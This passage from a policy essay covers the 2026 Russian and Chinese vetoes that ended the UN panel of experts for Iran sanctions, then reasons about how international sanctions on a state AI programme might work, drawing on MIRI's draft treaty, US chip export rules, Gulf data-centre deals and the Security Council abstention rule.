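The snapback also restored a sanctions committee and a panel of experts for Iran, at least on paper. The panel never had any members. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that appointments required consensus, and that in April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates the UN had proposed. The committee could not work either, because the Council had not agreed on a chair. Consensus, which had let the United States and Britain hold up Iraq's contracts in the 661 Committee, now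 let Russia and China keep the whole system of supervision for Iran idle.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations. The next day Russia and China opposed a push to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The Council voted eleven to two, with two abstentions, to hold a meeting about the committee despite their objection. Russia and China could not veto the meeting because the decision to hold it was procedural.

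A week later, on 17 September, the Council voted on an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but this decision was substantive, so the Russian and Chinese votes against it counted as vetoes. The panel's mandate ended before it had any experts.

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China wanted "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, answered that the snapback had been illegal, so the proposal had no legal basis. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue when resolution 2231 expired, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. Their legal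 argument explains why they would refuse to staff a panel for Iran but not Russia's veto over North Korea, where nobody had used a snapback, which makes Locetta's accusation more persuasive.

After the vetoes, Britain's ambassador told the UN General Assembly that the sanctions were still binding on every UN member, but that losing the Panel of Experts would make the Council's work harder (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

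On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, announced that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join. He did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Waltz also said the United States had information that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and he gave this as an example of what independent experts should investigate. Without such experts, other governments have little evidence beyond the American claim.

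Neither side had changed its position by mid-November. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reported that the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had reaffirmed that its members would carry out the restored sanctions.

### Legal obligations and enforcement

A voting rule can keep sanctions legally binding, but it cannot make a permanent member enforce them. Binding sanctions still help governments that want to enforce them, because those governments can point to a common list of banned goods and a legal duty to stop their companies from selling them. How much the sanctions hurt the target depends on what the other governments do.

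Suppose that countries refusing to enforce a ban supplied a share s of the banned goods beforehand, and that they can replace a share r of what everyone else used to supply. The target can then still obtain this share of its former supply:

s + r × (1 − s)

If the countries that refuse to apply a ban provide 20 percent of the target's supply and can replace half of what the others sold, the target keeps 60 percent of its supply, although the ban legally covers all of it. If they can replace 90 percent, the target keeps 92 percent. Arms embargoes are especially vulnerable to this because one large arms exporter may be able to supply most of what the target needs.

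Governments that oppose sanctions may still enforce them. France and Russia wanted the embargo on Iraq lifted, but Resolution 661 set no end date, and both accepted that the embargo was law while it lasted. Russia and China say that the sanctions on Iran ended on a date the Council itself had set, so they can ignore the sanctions while claiming to respect the Council.

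## What this suggests for sanctions on an AI programme

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known international sanctions regime for AI programmes. Any lesson from Iraq is therefore an inference about a hypothetical case, in which a state or state-backed AI programme is under international sanctions for breaking an agreed limit. But governments and companies already have a great deal of money in AI chips and data centres abroad, and their recent deals suggest who might resist such sanctions and why.

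### No agreed limit to enforce

On 23 September 2026, executives from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for a licensing system for the most advanced AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Britain supported global standards.

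Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for AI rules to enforce. At a summit in Barbados he urged governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He made a similar appeal to the Security Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN already has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI, but he described them as a forum and a source of evidence, and neither is an enforcement body.

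### What proposed agreements say about enforcement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would limit training, the computing process that produces a model. Training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and inspectors would monitor any that uses more than 10^22.

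An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. A suspected violation would go through these steps:

1. A party raises its concern. The accused party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that fails, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused party must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.
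4. Except in emergencies, countries must try other measures before Protective Actions. The draft suggests trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself or a friend. Appealing to the Security Council would not solve this, because both countries have a veto there too. Members' duty to help with enforcement is also weak. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that they need not enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against them. Resolution 661, by contrast, ordered every state to stop trading with Iraq.

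Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for Protective Actions. They require any country that takes such an action to publish the conditions on which it will stop. But this requirement does not cover the sanctions that come before Protective Actions, so the draft is clearer about how a bombing campaign would end than about how an embargo would. This could lead to another dispute like the one over paragraph 22.

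The draft handles countries outside the agreement better. It would deny them AI chips that could be used dangerously without supervision, but they could presumably regain access by joining and accepting inspections. Washington never offered Iraq such a clear way to get sanctions lifted.

### A smaller state with foreign chips and capital

Suppose that a small state hosts a prohibited programme in data centres that American companies supplied and Chinese companies rent. Similar arrangements already exist for lawful work. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy those chips, but apparently could rent time on them in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

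The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses technology exports, issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, counts for 15,824 units by the figures in MIRI's draft, so the limit equals about 758 H100s.

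The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. American companies could therefore keep building in those countries while their foreign competitors waited for licences.

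A host state under sanctions could exploit such interests much as Iraq did. If the sanctions allowed civilian computing, the host could rent it cheaply to companies from friendly permanent members. A discount of ten cents an hour on each of 10,000 chips would be worth about $8.8 million a year. If recipients could resell the right to rent at that price, the right would work much like an Iraqi oil allocation.

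If American companies owned the data centres, the American position would be harder to predict. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for data centres that American companies own there, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Nothing suggests that Qatar has a dangerous programme. But sanctions on a country with similar ownership would hurt American companies, while American law would give Washington a direct way to shut down most of the chips.

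The Council could probably impose sanctions more easily in this case than in the other two, because they would not threaten any permanent member's own programme or close ally. The harder dispute would come later, over enforcing and easing the sanctions, as it did with Iraq.

### A close partner of a permanent member

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the broadest access to American AI chips in the Gulf. In May 2025 it began building the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States. Microsoft owns shares in G42, the UAE's leading AI company. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in the American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

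In July 2026 Washington let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. It did so to reward the UAE for its support during the American war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. The UAE also hosts American military bases and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Although a pledge is not the same as revenue, this one is more than twenty times the value of all the oil Iraq sold under the Oil-for-Food Programme.

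The UAE has broken no international AI limit, because none exists. If a partner this close did break one, the United States would very probably veto sanctions or insist on mild ones. It would be hard to tell whether money was the reason, because chip access followed military cooperation in July. Iraq's trade presents the same problem of reverse causation.

Washington could instead press its partner privately. The licence-free access expires on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies become American or obtain a new approval. Washington would not need a Security Council vote to threaten to let it lapse, and a partner that relies on American chips might take that threat more seriously than a draft resolution. But the less willing the American government was to lose the business, the weaker the threat would be.

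### A permanent member's own programme

If China or the United States ran the prohibited programme, it would veto UN sanctions before they began. The reverse veto would not help, because it can only preserve sanctions the Council has already imposed. This case matters most because, according to Scher and colleagues, most advanced AI development is centred in these two countries.

Other countries could still impose sanctions of their own. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but commercial pressure has already loosened these controls. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied intensely to sell the H200, an older chip, in China, and President Donald Trump agreed in late 2025. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and received approval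 for nearly 880,000. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that the head of the licensing agency pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The American government also acquired a financial interest in exceptions to its own controls, because it was to receive 25 percent of the revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Nvidia's licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so the government's share would be about $600 million.

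China, however, restricted H200 imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why. The sales had made up only 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue but, as with French exports to Iraq, a small share was still enough for a company to lobby over.

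The comparison is limited because these controls were meant to slow a rival's AI in general, and Washington might enforce a ban more strictly if it thought a particular programme could kill people. American controls also could not restrain an American programme.

Scher and colleagues mention a mechanism that would need no vote, so a veto could not block it. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, allowing either country to shut down the other's permanently. Each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switches in an unrelated crisis, and neither seems likely to accept that soon.

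### Contracts, loans and licensed trade

A data-centre agreement could easily become a deferred contract. Many data centres are built in phases over several years, so sanctions could arrive when a company has finished the first phase and is counting on the rest of the work. Nvidia's partners, for example, plan to install more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. Like Lukoil, a company in this position would want sanctions to end while the government that promised it the work was still in power.

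Oil in the ground keeps much of its value during a long embargo, while AI chips quickly become outdated. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. The earlier formula for a deferred contract can include this loss as a further rate, d:

V × h / (h + r + d)

Take a contract that would be worth $1 billion (V) if sanctions ended today, with a discount rate (r) of 10 percent and no risk of cancellation. Two yearly rates of lifting (h) give these results:

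| Yearly loss of value (d) | Value today if h = 0.1 | Value today if h = 0.5 | Gain from faster relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $833 million | $333 million |
| 0.3 | $200 million | $556 million | $356 million |

A contract that loses value as its chips age is worth less than one that keeps its value, but its holder gains slightly more from having sanctions lifted sooner. Companies with such contracts might therefore lobby hard for the first year or two and then give up. A right to fill a site with whatever chips are current would keep its value better, because land and electricity become outdated more slowly.

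Licensed trade would probably be large. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI, so companies could still sell computing for permitted purposes. These companies would profit while sanctions lasted and might prefer wider exemptions over an end to sanctions, as some traders probably did under the Oil-for-Food Programme.

Lenders would also have a reason to ask for exemptions if sanctions froze their borrowers' payments. In June 2026 Core42 obtained $550 million in financing from HSBC, a British bank. Russia's claim on Iraq was about fifteen times as large, even before interest, and belonged to the state, so one bank loan would matter less to a government, though many loans of this size might matter more.

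Iraq had no close equivalent to investments such as MGX's in American AI companies. Freezing such investments could make it harder for those companies to raise money, and the companies would lobby the government that had to enforce the sanctions.

### Disputed conditions and civilian harm

American chip policy already contains a vague condition. G42 and Core42 can keep their licence-free access after April 2027 if they become "US companies", but the rule does not define the term. It could mean registering in an American state, moving their headquarters or selling a majority stake. EnterpriseAM found that American export-control experts had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously. Like Iraq under "all relevant resolutions", the companies face a test that Washington can interpret as it likes.

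Goldberg points out in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Resolution 687 could at least define a banned missile by its range. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" systems would let each permanent member apply its own definition when imposing sanctions and when deciding whether to lift them.

Compliance would be harder to prove for an AI programme than it was for Iraq. A trained model is a computer file, which its owner can copy and hide. Iraq destroyed missiles in secret and could not prove it, even though wreckage remained. A state that deleted a model would leave nothing for inspectors to examine, and they could never rule out another copy. If sanctions relief required proof that no copies existed, a suspicious permanent member of the Security Council could block relief forever, and the target state would have little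 reason to cooperate.

A ban on advanced chips alone should do civilians far less harm than the embargo on Iraq did, because it would not stop imports of food or medicine. Shutting down data centres already in use would be more serious. Attacks in March 2026 damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of the affected zones. Sanctions would not physically damage data centres, but suddenly shutting them down could cut off hospitals, banks or public offices that depended on them.

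The target would have good reason to exaggerate the harm sanctions cause. It could also call them an attempt to keep poor countries behind. Guterres has warned that an "AI divide" could create other divisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The fate of UNICEF's mortality figures suggests that independent staff should measure the effects from the start, without relying on interviewers the sanctioned government supplies.

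### What makes AI different

Sanctions on chips would be easier to enforce than those on oil were, because chip production is concentrated. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Washington could stop most new supplies to a small state even if Russia and China refused to help.

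This advantage may not last. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over China's own market. If China had enough to export, it could replace much of what the United States withheld, though its chips might be less capable. An embargo would also leave the target with every chip it already had.

A chip embargo would probably weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level at which monitoring begins. The draft agreement bans research into better algorithms for this reason, but a state that had broken the agreement might ignore the ban. A chip embargo could therefore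 lose most of its force in less than half the almost thirteen years that the embargo on Iraq lasted.

Sanctions would therefore be most useful before the target finished training a dangerous model. Restoring them afterwards through a snapback could not take the model away, but it could still limit how many copies the target ran, because running them also requires chips.

### Measurable conditions and staged relief

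The Council could avoid some of the disputes it had over Iraq by tying sanctions relief to conditions that inspectors can measure. MIRI's draft includes two: no group of chips outside monitored sites more powerful than 16 H100s, and access to suspected sites within 24 hours. Inspectors could check both without proving that no copy of a model survived.

Fixed limits would become too generous as algorithms improved. But if the Council tightened them whenever it liked, the target could fairly complain that the conditions kept changing. A timetable published when the sanctions began would be better. It might cut the limit on training by two-thirds each year, for example. The timetable would still need correcting if progress were much faster or slower than expected.

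Relief could also come in stages, as China proposed for Iraq in 1999. In the earlier example, full relief was worth 100 to the target and complying meant a loss of 20, but the target had no reason to comply if it expected Washington to refuse relief. A first step might mean a loss of only 5 and earn relief worth 25. If the Council made that relief nearly automatic, the target might have a 90 percent chance of receiving it by complying and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Complying would then bring an expected gain of 20 for a loss of 5, so the target should accept.

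In the early stages, the Council should offer relief that it can take back. An operator abroad can switch off rented computing, but chips stay in the country once they arrive. The first reward might therefore be access to monitored data centres abroad, with chips to follow much later. Small rewards could take effect when inspectors gave a positive report, without another vote. Lifting the chip ban by mistake in the final stage could be irreversible, so it would be reasonable to keep a Council vote for that decision.

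Sanctioning governments would also have to keep their promises. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, says one likely difficulty for future agreements is continuing to enforce promises to share AI's benefits.

### Disclosing or banning deferred contracts

The Council could require companies to tell a sanctions committee about any contract, loan or investment connected with the target. This would show, before a vote, which permanent members had money at stake. National disclosure has already had some effect. In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the licensing data for chip sales to China, which added to the pressure for tighter controls. But the approvals were months old by then, and the document did not list the chips that the approved Chinese companies had applied for.

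The rules would also need to cover small stakes. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it did not say how much Gulf investors owned, because none had reached the 5 percent at which disclosure is required. Even a 1 or 2 percent stake in a company worth more than $1 trillion would be worth more than $10 billion.

A ban on deferred contracts would go further than disclosure. It would stop a sanctioned government from promising valuable work to companies from friendly countries, so those countries' governments would have less to gain for their own firms by lifting sanctions. But France hoped for two oil contracts in Iraq and had signed neither, so a ban limited to signed contracts would not have affected it. The ban would have to cover negotiations too, which companies can hide more easily. Disclosure is probably more practical, though it would only expose a conflict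 of interest without removing it.

### Why interested members need not abstain

A permanent member could veto binding sanctions on its own AI programme, even though Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires "a party to a dispute" to abstain from voting on some decisions. That duty applies only to decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. The Council imposes binding sanctions under Chapter VII.

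Even under Chapter VI, a financial interest would not by itself oblige a Council member to abstain from a vote. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), a member must abstain only if the decision is substantive, there is a dispute, and the member is a party to it. France negotiated for Iraqi oil, but that alone would hardly have made it a party to Iraq's dispute with the Council.

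The rule has also fallen out of use. A member last abstained because of it in 1960. In 2014 Russia vetoed a Chapter VI resolution on Ukraine, and no member argued that Russia had to abstain. In *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (2025), the law professor Akira Kato proposes an interpretation that would revive the duty. If governments accepted it, a permanent member might have to abstain when the Council voted under Chapter VI on whether to investigate its AI programme, but it could still veto the sanctions.

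Extending the duty to sanctions would require a Charter amendment, which every permanent member would have to ratify. Voluntary restraint in using the veto looks little more promising. Existing proposals to limit the veto mainly concern mass atrocities, and Russia, the United States and China have not agreed even to those, according to Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*. The proposals would not cover a dangerous AI programme that had not yet hurt anyone.

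Abstention would also be hard to apply fairly. If any commercial interest counted, all five permanent members might have had to abstain on Iraq, since American and British oil companies had contacted Baghdad too. A resolution would then have needed nine of the ten elected members' votes, so two of them could have blocked it.

An AI agreement could require an accused country to abstain from voting on its own case. This would not work in MIRI's two-member Executive Council, where the only member left to vote would be the accused country's main rival. It would be more workable under an earlier draft agreement on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III of that draft proposed a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. The permanent members would have to accept the rule before any of them knew which programme it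 would be used against.
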